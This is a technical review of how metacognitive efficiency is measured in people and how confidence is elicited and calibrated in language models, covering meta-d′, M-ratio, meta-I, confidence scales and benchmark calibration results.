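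Estimates of meta-d′ are unreliable when each person has completed few trials. People seldom make mistakes with high confidence, so some response counts may be zero, and the usual remedy of adding a small number to every count can distort the result. Fleming's hierarchical Bayesian model instead estimates everyone's M-ratio at once, assuming that the values in a group come from a common distribution. People with little data then have less influence on the group's average, and their own estimates move closer to it. The model produces a range of plausible values instead of a single figure.

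In simulated groups of 20 people with a known M-ratio, the standard methods too often found a deviation from that value when each person had fewer than about 200 trials. The hierarchical model had this problem only below about 50 trials. Fleming used the hierarchical model to compare seven patients with damage at the front of the prefrontal cortex with 19 healthy people on a visual task. The patients had lower efficiency, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. The model's estimates for individuals are not independent of one another, so researchers cannot put them into an ordinary t-test.

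### Ratios above 1

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence is as good as the evidence behind the answer allows. But people may also have other evidence when they judge their confidence. For example, someone who presses "left" in a hurry may realise a moment later that the patch tilted right, and then report low confidence because of evidence she didn't use in her answer.

*Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) simulates a person as an "actor" who answers and a "rater" who judges the answer. The rater receives a noisy copy of the actor's evidence and further evidence of its own. In both main examples, the actor has a d′ of 1 and is right 69% of the time. The M-ratio is 1.7 when the rater's own evidence is weak and 4.5 when it is strong.

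An M-ratio above 1 can also come from the choice of stimuli. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, explains that mixing easy and hard stimuli inflates the estimate because confidence can then follow difficulty. Many experiments mix them because the software makes the task harder after correct answers and easier after mistakes to keep accuracy similar across participants. For reasons like these, Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, advises against assuming that a ratio above 1 means confidence drew on extra evidence, or that a ratio below 1 means evidence was lost.

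The assumption of two bell curves matters too. Dayan discusses Rahnev and Fleming's case of a person who either knows the answer for certain or guesses. On questions with two options, someone who knows 38% of the answers and guesses the rest will get about 69% right, the same as an observer with a d′ of 1. If she says which answers were guesses, her AUROC is 0.78, well above the 0.66 that is ideal under signal detection theory at that accuracy. She needs no unusual insight, because guessing feels different from knowing. General-knowledge questions probably resemble this case more closely than judgments about faint stripes do.

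### Metacognitive information

Dayan proposed a measure that does not require a model of how people reach their answers. Metacognitive information, or meta-I, is the amount by which someone's confidence reduces our uncertainty about whether the answer is right. It is calculated from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. If a is the share of correct answers, the entropy of correctness is:

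H = −a × log₂(a) − (1 − a) × log₂(1 − a)

Meta-I is this entropy minus the average entropy that remains once we know the confidence level. For the earlier table of 100 answers, 70 of them correct, the entropy of correctness is 0.881 bits. Among the 51 answers with 90% confidence, 88.2% are correct, so the remaining entropy is 0.523 bits. It is 0.954 bits for the 24 answers at 70% and 0.971 bits for the 25 answers at 50%. The weighted average is 0.738 bits, so meta-I is 0.881 − 0.738 ≈ 0.143 bits.

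Changing the labels to 99%, 98% and 97% would not alter this result, and neither would swapping them, because meta-I does not depend on their order. A person who said 50% whenever she was right and 90% whenever she was wrong would have the highest possible meta-I and an AUROC of 0. Estimates of meta-I also tend to be too high in small samples. With 100 answers and three confidence levels, random ratings would produce about 0.014 bits on average. Dayan corrects for this by shuffling the data to see how much apparent information arises by chance.

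Dayan turns meta-I into a measure of efficiency by dividing it by one of two quantities. Meta-I2r is meta-I divided by the entropy of correctness. For the table it is 0.143 / 0.881, or about 0.16, so confidence removes about 16% of the uncertainty about which answers are right. Meta-I1r is meta-I divided by the value that an ideal signal detection observer with the same d′ would reach, which makes it more like the M-ratio.

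A meta-I2r of 0.16 is better than it may sound. Dayan calculates that an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 has a meta-I of 0.052 bits. That observer is right 69% of the time, so the entropy of correctness is 0.89 bits and meta-I2r is about 0.06. The person in the table has almost three times as much metacognitive information at nearly the same accuracy. If her questions had two options, the most likely explanation would be that some were much harder than others. The comparison also shows that meta-I2r still depends on task performance, since an ideal observer can have a low value when the task is hard.

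Dayan recommends meta-I1r when confidence is based mostly on the same evidence as the answer, and meta-I2r when the rater has much better evidence than the actor. In his simulation with strong private evidence, meta-I1r was 12, which is hard to interpret, while meta-I2r was 0.7, meaning that confidence removed most of the uncertainty.

Meta-I also reflects finer distinctions in confidence. Someone who rates answers with an 82% chance of being right differently from those with an 88% chance provides more information than someone who gives both the same rating, but the extra precision has little direct effect on the M-ratio. Dayan reanalysed an experiment in which 20 people judged the tilt of striped patches, and found that meta-I rose, up to a point, as he divided their confidence scale into more levels.

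A more basic limitation of the M-ratio, listed by Fitousi (2025) in *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, is that it applies only to tasks with two kinds of stimulus and two responses. It therefore does not suit the open-ended questions that people usually ask language models. Fitousi considers meta-I unsuitable for tasks with more than two options as well, and offers a generalised version. But the basic meta-I calculation needs only a confidence level and a mark of right or wrong for each answer, as the table of 100 answers shows. Only meta-I1r depends on d′. Fitousi computed several information measures for a task in which people matched faces, and reports that they largely agreed.

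### Typical values in people

The largest collection of human results comes from the Confidence Database, a shared archive of experiments with confidence ratings. It held 145 datasets when Guggenmos analysed it, and his sample had 6,912 participants. Among those with at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5, the median M-ratio was about 0.8. Even in this group, 2.4% had a negative M-ratio and 4% had one above 1.5. Guggenmos regards such values as unrealistic, and they were more common in studies with fewer trials.

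The average M-ratio varies between tasks. Palmer, David and Fleming (2014), in *Effects of age on metacognitive efficiency*, tested adults aged 18 to 84. In a visual task, participants said which of two brief displays contained a patch that stood out. The mean M-ratio was 1.08 among 53 people, but the software adjusted the task's difficulty throughout, which may have raised the M-ratio. In a memory task, participants studied lists of 50 words and then picked the studied word from each of several pairs. The mean was 0.73 among 38 people, and individual values ranged from −2.25 to 1.85. Efficiency declined with age on the visual task (r = −0.38), although accuracy did not, and showed no clear relationship with age on the memory task.

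Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) found the opposite ranking in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* Their 181 participants, young adults recruited at a French university, were less metacognitively efficient when judging which of two circles contained more dots than when answering general-knowledge questions or remembering pairs of words. Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that signal detection theory may describe memory less well than perception, partly because people may recollect a word completely or not at all. An M-ratio of 1.1 on a perception task and 0.7 on a memory task therefore does not show that people understand their perception better than their memory.

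### How much of the effect of performance remains

If the M-ratio fully corrected for task performance, it would not change with d′. This is hard to test because d′ is the denominator of the M-ratio. When a researcher happens to overestimate someone's d′, the M-ratio comes out too low, and the two will seem negatively related. Guggenmos avoided the problem by calculating d′ from one half of each person's trials and the M-ratio from the other half.

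The M-ratio still fell slightly as d′ rose (regression coefficient −0.08, standard error 0.03). The difference between meta-d′ and d′, which some researchers use instead of the ratio, fell more steeply (−0.17), as did the hierarchical version of the M-ratio (−0.19). Taking the logarithm of the M-ratio removed the relationship in the main analysis, but a weak one reappeared when Guggenmos pooled people from all the studies.

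Simulations that added noise to people's confidence ratings reproduced much of this pattern. The M-ratio was constant only if the ratings were perfect or completely random. With moderate noise, the M-ratio fell to zero as performance approached chance and also declined slowly once d′ rose above about 2.

Rahnev tested 17 measures on six datasets from the Confidence Database, all from two-choice perceptual tasks. To check their validity, he lowered the confidence ratings for a few correct answers by one point and raised the ratings for a few wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. In one dataset, altering 2% of the trials reduced average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98. This shows that the measures respond when confidence becomes less informative, but it doesn't rule out that they also respond to other factors.

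He then compared each measure on harder and easier versions of the same task, and altered people's ratings to imitate a habit of giving low or high confidence. The table shows how much a selection of the measures changed, in Cohen's d (the difference in units of standard deviations). A perfect measure of efficiency would have zeros in both columns.

| Measure | Easier task | Higher average confidence |
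|---|---|---|
| Meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 AUROC | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| Gamma | 2.95 | −0.61 |
| Meta-d′ minus d′ | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 | 0.27 |

The M-ratio therefore removes most of the effect of performance, but slightly overcorrects. The remaining effect will rarely matter in a small experiment, but Guggenmos warns that in a large one it could create a false difference between groups that differ in skill. The second column also suggests that the AUROC may not be free of bias, since the AUROC rose by half a standard deviation when people's ratings shifted upwards.

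Rahnev excluded people who got fewer than 60% or more than 95% of their answers right, so these results may not hold outside that range. He also advises researchers to aim for a d′ above 1, or about 69% correct, because dividing by a d′ close to zero makes the M-ratio unstable. Some of the remaining relationship between d′ and the M-ratio might be real. Guggenmos suggests that people who are good at a task may also be good at judging their answers, or that concentrating on the task may leave less attention for judging them. These explanations are less convincing when the same person sees clearer and fainter versions of one stimulus, as in some of Rahnev's data.

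Rahnev concludes that none of the other measures clearly outperforms the M-ratio, and he still recommends it as the default. He did not test meta-I. He advises researchers whose results might depend on performance or average confidence to check the M-ratio against measures based on explicit models of how confidence goes wrong.

### Whether efficiency is a general ability

If some people are generally better at judging their own answers, their efficiency should be stable over time and similar across tasks. The evidence for stability over time is weak. Rahnev found that even 100 trials were enough for consistent scores within a session, with results from odd and even trials correlating above 0.83 for all 17 measures. But in the one dataset where people came back on several days (70 participants), the scores changed considerably. The M-ratio's reliability from one day to another was 0.42 with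 400 trials a day and 0.16 with 50, where 1 is perfect. No measure that corrects for performance reached 0.5. Some uncorrected measures did better, but possibly only because d′ was fairly stable (0.84).

Guggenmos had reported lower consistency, with correlations of 0.6 or less when there were fewer than 400 trials. He called this test-retest reliability, but Rahnev points out that the analysis compared halves of the same data. Rahnev attributes the lower correlations to the variety of conditions within many of the datasets. Among studies with at least 400 trials, the correlation also varied with task design, averaging 0.83 when people gave their answer and confidence in a single response and 0.51 when they gave them separately.

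Unstable scores make real correlations between tasks hard to detect, so earlier failures to find them are weak evidence that efficiency is specific to each domain. Palmer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between perception and memory in 32 people. Without two outliers, it was 0.25 and no longer statistically significant.

Mazancieux and colleagues used a larger sample to address this. Their participants did the dot, general-knowledge and word-pair tasks, plus a working-memory task in which they added up the numbers in a string of letters and digits. They used a hierarchical model to estimate the correlation in efficiency between each pair of tasks. The six correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.69, and the 95% interval excluded zero for five of them. Some of these pairs showed no significant correlation in performance, so a general difference in skill is unlikely to explain the correlations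 in efficiency. People who were more confident on one task also tended to be more confident on the others, with correlations from 0.19 to 0.39.

But the result depends heavily on the method of analysis. Each task had only 40 trials, and when Mazancieux and colleagues estimated each person's M-ratio separately, only two of the six correlations were significant. They had planned to use the AUROC and chose the hierarchical model after collecting the data. Their simulations support this choice, since the hierarchical model came closer to the true correlations with 40 trials per task. Even so, the intervals are wide. The interval for the highest correlation, between the dot task and general knowledge, runs from 0.36 to 0.94.

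Mazancieux and colleagues suggest that this correlation was high because both tasks contained visible signs of difficulty. Two circles with similar numbers of dots look hard to compare, and most people can guess that a question about an obscure actor will be harder than one about a star. It is less obvious which word pairs will be hard to remember, and the dot task correlated least with the word-pair task. If they are right, the ability to recognise hard questions is part of what people carry from one task to another.

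## Which signal counts as a model's confidence

Every measure described so far needs one confidence value for each answer. Researchers get this value from people by asking for it, but they can get it from a language model in at least six ways, which can give very different values for the same answer.

The following pages use the question of how the physicist Pierre Curie died as an example. A horse-drawn carriage ran him over in Paris in 1906, but radiation sickness is a tempting wrong answer because he had worked with radium for years. In the example, a model replies, "A horse-drawn carriage ran him over." The confidence values for this reply are invented, but researchers use all of the methods they illustrate.

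### Stated numbers and hedging words

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. A prompt from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) begins "State your confidence as an integer between 0 and 100", then explains what 0, 70 and 100 mean and forbids any reasoning. For the Curie answer, the model might write 95.

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested several ways of asking a model for its confidence. In some, the model reasoned before stating a number, or gave several guesses with a probability for each. In another, it stated its confidence in each step of a solution and the results were multiplied, so five steps at 90% each would give 59%. In self-probing, the model judged its answer in a new conversation, on the theory that people find other people's mistakes more easily than their own.

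A confidence level that a model states as a number applies to the content of its answer, however the answer is worded, and anyone who can send the model a message can get one. But the number may reflect which numbers the model tends to write as much as how uncertain it is about the answer.

If the model writes "almost certain" instead of a number, the researcher has to convert the phrase into one. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried using either a survey of 123 people about what such phrases mean or the model's accuracy on a separate set of questions where it had chosen the same phrase. "Almost certain" might be 0.93 by the first method and 0.78 by the second.

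Measured calibration depends partly on how researchers convert a model's phrases into numbers. For the version of ChatGPT that Tian and colleagues tested, basing the conversion on past accuracy instead of the survey reduced the calibration error on one set of questions from 0.31 to 0.13. The improvement came from the researchers' conversion table, since the model used the same kinds of phrases in both cases.

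Phrases are also coarse, although numbers may be hardly any finer in practice. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, models asked for a number between 0 and 1 used at most 11 levels, all multiples of 0.1, compared with the 6 levels of a Likert scale (a short scale with fixed steps). Steyvers and Peters cite work in which models converted phrases such as "likely" into percentages much as people do on average. This shows that the models have learned what the phrases mean, but it doesn't show that they use them when an answer is doubtful.

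### The probability of the answer's wording

For a model that reveals its token probabilities, no question about confidence is necessary. Suppose the seven tokens of the Curie answer have these probabilities:

| A | horse | -drawn | carriage | ran | him | over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Their product, the probability of the whole wording, is about 0.065. Since every extra token lowers the product, long answers look less certain than short ones. Researchers therefore often use the length-normalised log-probability, which Cacioli defines as the average of the logarithms:

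(1/L) × Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here L is the number of tokens and tᵢ is the token at position i. For the Curie answer, the average is −0.39, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.68.

The three lowest probabilities in the table mostly reflect word choice, not doubt about how Curie died. The answer could just as well have begun with "He" instead of "A", or used "wagon" instead of "carriage" and "hit" instead of "ran". Averaging over tokens corrects for length, but an answer with many natural wordings will still score lower than an equally certain answer with only one.

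A false statement can also receive a high probability. Xiong and colleagues give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", in which each word follows naturally from the ones before it. Averaging over a whole answer can also hide one doubtful name or date among many predictable words. Cacioli therefore describes the log-probability as partly a measure of fluency. It still contains some information about correctness, since accuracy rose from each quarter to the next when he sorted the answers of four small open models into quarters by log-probability.

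### The probability of "true"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the problem of wording by having the model judge an answer it had already produced. They showed it the question and the answer, offered the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and recorded the probability of each letter as the next token. P(True) is A's share of the two letters' combined probability. If A has a probability of 0.54 for the Curie answer and B has 0.36, P(True) is 0.54 / 0.90, or 0.60.

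P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct, was poorly calibrated in the models tested when the prompt contained no worked examples. It was usually close to 50%, so a value of 60% might be high for a particular model. Adding examples mainly improved calibration, and showing the model five of its own answers to the same question also improved its judgements.

Models had more trouble judging their own answers than smaller models' answers. This may be because a model finds its own mistakes plausible. Kadavath and colleagues also point out that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote a piece of text.

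### Agreement among repeated answers

Because software usually picks tokens partly at random, the same question can produce different answers. Xiong and colleagues measure confidence as the share of answers to the repeated question that match the original answer. Suppose ten further answers to the Curie question include one that repeats the original wording, seven that describe the same accident in other words, and two that give radiation sickness as the cause. Agreement is 0.10 if only identical wordings count and 0.80 if all answers with the same meaning count.

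Tian and colleagues used another language model to group answers by meaning. This removes most of the effect of wording, but the second model can misjudge whether two answers match, such as "a road accident" and "a carriage ran him over". The team drew ten answers per question, and using twenty did not noticeably improve calibration.

Xiong and colleagues also combine agreement with stated confidence, by adding up the confidence given for the matching answers and dividing by the total for all answers. If the eight accounts of the accident each came with 95% confidence and the two of radiation sickness with 60%, the result would be 7.6 / 8.8, or 0.86. In another variant, they add a misleading hint to the question and check whether the answer changes.

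Agreement measures how stable an answer is, which is not quite the same as how likely it is to be right. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it every time. Answers can also vary because a question has many right answers, as when a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100, an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans. A model that picked numbers at random would be right about three-quarters of the time, but its answers would rarely agree. Agreement also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is. At a temperature of zero, the answers are normally all the same, so agreement is 1 for every question.

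### Classifiers trained on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier whose input is a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing text. The researcher records the activations for many answers, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains the probe to predict those marks from the activations. The trained probe then estimates the probability that a new answer is right, such as 0.85.

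A probe can find information that does not appear in the model's text, but researchers fit it using a record of which answers were right, which the model may lack. Good calibration on similar questions is therefore partly a result of the fitting. The probe may also rely on signs of difficulty that are not specific to the model, or on information that has no effect on what the model writes.

Kadavath and colleagues trained a related classifier to predict, before the model answered a question, whether it would get it right. They called the classifier's output P(IK), for "I know". For each question, they sampled 30 answers from the model and used the share that were correct as the training target. They trained the whole model along with the classifier, whereas an ordinary probe leaves the model unchanged.

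After training on trivia, the classifier separated questions the largest model could answer from those it could not with an AUROC of 0.86. On a story-completion task, the AUROC was only 0.61, but it rose to 0.85 when the training included that task. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text to check whether the classifier had merely learned which questions are hard in general. Each classifier was somewhat better at predicting its own model's success than the other's, which suggests that at least part of the signal was specific to the model.

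### The same answer by each method

| Signal | Value for the Curie answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.95 | The figure the model writes when asked |
| "Almost certain", by survey | 0.93 | How people interpret the phrase |
| "Almost certain", by past accuracy | 0.78 | How often the model was right when it used the phrase |
| Probability of the wording | 0.065 | How likely the model was to produce this exact text |
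| Length-normalised probability | 0.68 | How predictable a typical token was |
| P(True) | 0.60 | How far the model favours "true" over "false" for this answer |
| Agreement, identical wording | 0.10 | How often the same text recurs |
| Agreement, same meaning | 0.80 | How often the same claim recurs |
| Probe | 0.85 | How far the activations resemble those behind earlier correct answers |

Finding out which of these values is best requires comparing them over many questions. Even the probability of the wording could have a high AUROC if every answer were a single name with one usual spelling. If some answers were names and others were sentences, that probability would rank them partly by form, and its AUROC would probably fall even if the model answered just as many questions correctly.

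### How the methods developed

Kadavath and colleagues studied models with up to 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Most of the models had only been pretrained. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the models assigned to the option letters were well calibrated, particularly in the larger models. Replacing one option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration. They also trained models to write their chance of answering a question correctly as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments and continued with the classifier.

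A year later, the most widely used models were commercial chatbots, and many did not reveal their token probabilities. Tian and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on three sets of factual questions and found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than what they called the model's conditional probabilities. On trivia, using stated confidence instead reduced the calibration error from 0.14 to 0.07 for ChatGPT and from 0.08 to 0.02 for GPT-4.

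Tian and colleagues estimated the conditional probabilities from ten repeated answers, so they were comparing stated numbers with agreement, not with token probabilities as readers have sometimes assumed. The advantage of stated numbers was also mostly in calibration. To measure how well each signal picked out the most reliable answers, they tracked accuracy as they dropped the least confident ones. On this measure, GPT-4's stated numbers did slightly worse than agreement on trivia (0.937 against 0.950), and the first Claude's did clearly worse (0.839 against 0.915).

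Asking for several guesses had a similar effect. When ChatGPT gave four guesses instead of one, its calibration error on science questions fell from 0.23 to 0.07, while the other measure hardly changed (0.744 to 0.763). Tian and colleagues compare this to the finding that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives.

Xiong and colleagues tested five models from the same period, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and found them highly overconfident, with most stated confidence values between 80% and 100%. Methods that used internal information such as token probabilities did better, with an AUROC of 0.605 compared with 0.522 for stated confidence. Xiong and colleagues called this gap narrow, but 0.522 is barely above chance (0.5), so the stated values in that comparison lacked most of the useful information. This is compatible with the results of Tian and colleagues, who compared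 different signals and found that the main advantage of stated confidence was in calibration, which AUROC does not measure.

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which changes what the answer's token probabilities mean. Each token's probability depends on the text before it, so if the reasoning ends with "so the total is 42", the answer "42" will have a probability close to 1 even if the reasoning was a guess. Comparing several complete attempts, each with its own reasoning, can still reveal that uncertainty through how often they agree. Stated confidence numbers have become the usual signal for commercial models, so it is now more important to know how those models use the scale.

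### Round numbers and the choice of scale

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, two Llama 4 models (Maverick and Scout) and two Qwen3 models of different sizes. They used 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge; 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K; and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Every prompt described the bottom of the confidence scale as no confidence at all and the top as absolute certainty, and only the numbers on the scale changed.

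On the usual 0 to 100 scale, the models used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values. Each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 for 42% of questions and was right on 85% of those. Xiong and colleagues found the same tendency to give high multiples of five in models from 2023, so it has persisted despite three years of progress.

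Dai and Wang then varied the number of steps, raised the bottom of the scale, and tried ranges with unusual endpoints. The next table gives the meta-d′ they report, averaged over the six models, and the values for the highest- and lowest-scoring models.

| Scale | Average of six models | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 1.08 |
| 0–10 | 1.47 | 1.75 | 1.20 |
| 0–20 | 1.61 | 1.92 | 1.34 |
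| 0–50 | 1.51 | 1.80 | 1.24 |
| 0–100 | 1.53 | 1.84 | 1.22 |
| 20–100 | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| 40–100 | 1.35 | 1.62 | 1.02 |
| 60–100 | 1.14 | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| 0–97 | 1.49 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| 0–73 | 1.39 | 1.71 | 1.05 |
| 7–79 | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.03 |
| 14–86 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 1.02 |
| 3–38 | 1.12 | 1.45 | 0.78 |

The 0–20 scale did best for every model, including an older Llama 3 model that Dai and Wang added for this part of the experiment. Compared with the 0–100 scale, it raised the M-ratio by 0.03 to 0.08. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so the scale affected the confidence reports and not the answers. On MMLU, GPT-5.2 also spread its replies more evenly over the 21 values of the 0–20 scale than over the 101 values of the 0–100 scale.

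Among the scales with round endpoints, the one that started at 60 gave the worst results. The models kept their replies close to 100 even for doubtful answers, which they should have rated closer to 60. On the 3–38 scale, between 9% and 21% of replies were well outside the permitted range, and most were still multiples of five.

Dai and Wang attribute these habits to how often round numbers occur in training text. As evidence, they show that the two open models they examined assigned most of the token probability to round numbers, and that these probabilities closely matched the numbers in the replies. But with the temperature at zero, the reply is the most probable token, so the two were bound to match. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the models' habits with how often each number appears in their training data.

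There are stronger reasons to doubt the sensitivity figures. Dai and Wang define meta-d′ using the shares of correct and wrong answers above a single confidence cut-off. This is closer to type 2 d′, an earlier measure that assumes two bell curves of equal width, than to the fitted meta-d′ used with people. A fixed cut-off also treats the scales differently. With a cut-off of 0.9, a reply of 19 out of 20 counts as high confidence but 9 out of 10 does not.

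They also calculate d′ from the confidence reports, whereas studies of people calculate it from the answers alone. Cacioli argues that an M-ratio calculated this way is close to 1 by construction and does not measure efficiency, so he dropped it from his own study.

Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. On MMLU, Gemini 3.1 Pro rated its confidence at 100 on 66% of questions and was right on 83% of those, compared with 82% overall. No answer can rank above the wrong ones rated 100, so its AUROC could be at most about 0.59, even if its lower ratings separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The same calculation for all three sets of questions gives an average limit of about 0.62, but Dai and Wang report 0.79.

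How much the 0–20 scale improves calibration depends on how the answers are binned. With bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's calibration error on MMLU fell from 0.082 on the 0–100 scale to 0.054 on the 0–20 scale. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. The evidence that models cluster on round numbers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that 0–20 is the best scale.

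### People's use of rating scales

People also tend to state confidence in multiples of five, as Xiong and colleagues note, and models may have learned the habit from them. Dai and Wang cite questionnaire research in which five to seven categories worked best for people. In their own experiment, 21 worked best for the models. They suggest that effort and fatigue limit how many categories people can use, but would not limit a model.

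The two results are hard to compare because the questionnaire studies evaluated scales by the reliability and validity of the ratings, while Dai and Wang used meta-d′. It is also unclear whether people's confidence ratings contain only five to seven useful levels, because Dayan found that finer divisions can carry more information.

### Signals that allow a comparison with people

Researchers can ask people how confident they are or observe what they do, but can't measure the probability of their wording as they can with a model. Comparing a model's log-probabilities with a person's stated confidence would mix two questions: whether the model has better information about its errors, and whether people lose information when they report their confidence. Comparisons using P(True) or probes have the same problem, because both rely on values from inside the model.

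Agreement among a model's repeated answers has a closer parallel in people. Steyvers and Peters note that it resembles Koriat's 2012 theory, in which people feel certain when the candidate answers that come to mind are consistent. But researchers can draw a model's answers independently, whereas a person who hears the same question ten times will remember her first answer, so agreement among her replies would partly measure memory.

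Behaviour is another possible signal of confidence. Steyvers and Peters describe rats that wait longer for a food reward when they are more likely to have chosen correctly, and consider token probabilities a similarly indirect sign. But unlike a rat, which gives up time by waiting, a model gives up nothing by assigning a probability to a token. Choosing whether to answer or skip a question, with the same penalty for mistakes, would allow a closer comparison because both people and models can do it.

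Stated numbers are the fairest way to compare graded confidence in people and models, as long as both see the same questions, use the same scale, and give their ratings at the same point. The model should rate its answer in the conversation where it gave it, because self-probing, which asks for the rating in a separate conversation, is more like asking a person to mark a stranger's work. Hedging words can also be used if the researcher converts them to numbers in the same way for people and models.

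Differences in how people and models use a confidence scale can affect a comparison of their AUROCs. A model that gives only three confidence values will produce many tied ratings, while a person moving a slider may produce almost none. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving both the same scale with only a few steps, and they can repeat the test with a different scale to check whether the ranking holds.

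## Calibration, sensitivity and efficiency measured in language models

### Calibration on very hard questions

Scale Labs publishes calibration figures for recent models on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 specialist questions that it built with the Center for AI Safety. Each model gives an answer and a confidence percentage, and OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answer with the key. Scale Labs reports the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which is the square root of the reliability term in the Brier score. Because this measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, it gives large gaps more weight than the expected calibration error does.

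When *Humanity's Last Exam* came out in early 2025, models typically answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 80 percentage points. Wikipedia's article on the test lists the figures for eight models as of 1 May 2026. The last column of the table gives the approximate calibration error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

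| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 64 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 92 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 95 |
| Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 96 |

Calibration errors have fallen a lot, but much of the drop comes from higher accuracy. If a model always reports 100% confidence, its calibration error falls from 96 to 54 when its accuracy rises from 4% to 46%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is only slightly better calibrated than such a model. This fits Dai and Wang's experiment, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the maximum confidence rating for 68% of questions.

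Higher accuracy does not fully explain lower calibration error. One model on the autumn 2026 leaderboard has 46.5% accuracy and an error of only 20, less than half that of Gemini, which has nearly the same accuracy. Among models with accuracy between 19% and 22%, errors range from 34 to 72. Newer models are not always better calibrated. The error fell from 49 for GPT-5 Pro to 38 for GPT-5.4 Pro, but rose from 46 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 47 for Opus 4.7.

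These figures probably exaggerate how overconfident the models are on ordinary questions. Contributors had to submit questions that several leading models got wrong, or, for multiple-choice questions, answered no better than chance. Gigerenzer and colleagues objected to tests of people that contained too many questions on which sensible reasoning fails, and this test favors such questions by design. In Dai and Wang's experiment, GPT-5.2 got most MMLU questions right, and its expected calibration error on that benchmark was only about 8 points.

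Mistakes in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because correct answers given with high confidence are marked wrong. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam could be wrong, according to an earlier version of the test's Wikipedia article. The team behind the test partially replicated the finding.

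### Reasoning before answering

Whether reasoning before answering improves a model's confidence depends partly on which signal a researcher measures.

Reasoning most clearly harms confidence signals based on token probabilities. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compares two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images. One version answers directly and the other is trained to reason first. The paper scores a confidence signal by how much the remaining answers improve when a user drops the least confident ones, where 1 is the best possible ordering and 0 is no better than random. For a signal based on how spread out the token probabilities were, the score fell from 0.735 without reasoning to 0.086 with it on photographs of pets, and from 0.413 to −0.056 on mathematics problems with pictures.

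When the researchers asked the direct version to reason step by step, its token-based confidence rose for wrong answers as well as right ones, as one would expect once the reasoning has settled on an answer. Agreement among repeated answers became a better signal with reasoning and performed best on average.

The evidence on stated confidence is less consistent. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that more reasoning makes models overconfident. The study varied the amount of reasoning through the prompt, for example by forbidding it or by asking for two or three sentences. One suggested explanation is that stated confidence reflects how fluent the preceding reasoning is, so a fluent but mistaken argument would raise it as much as a sound one. However, the result may not hold for models trained to reason, because such training differs from telling a model to write more sentences.

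Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, found that these two reasoning models had much lower calibration errors on *Humanity's Last Exam* than earlier models. But the new models differed from the earlier ones in other ways besides reasoning, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasons before it answers, and its calibration error is still 51.

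Part of the disagreement may come from asking for confidence at different points. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning, that it can solve the question, from its confidence afterwards, that its answer is right. Suppose a model solves a problem in six attempts out of ten. Before it starts, the ideal confidence is 60%. After it finishes, the ideal is close to 100% for the six successful attempts and close to 0% for the four failures. A model that still gives 60% every time would be perfectly calibrated on this problem, but its confidence would not use any information from its reasoning.

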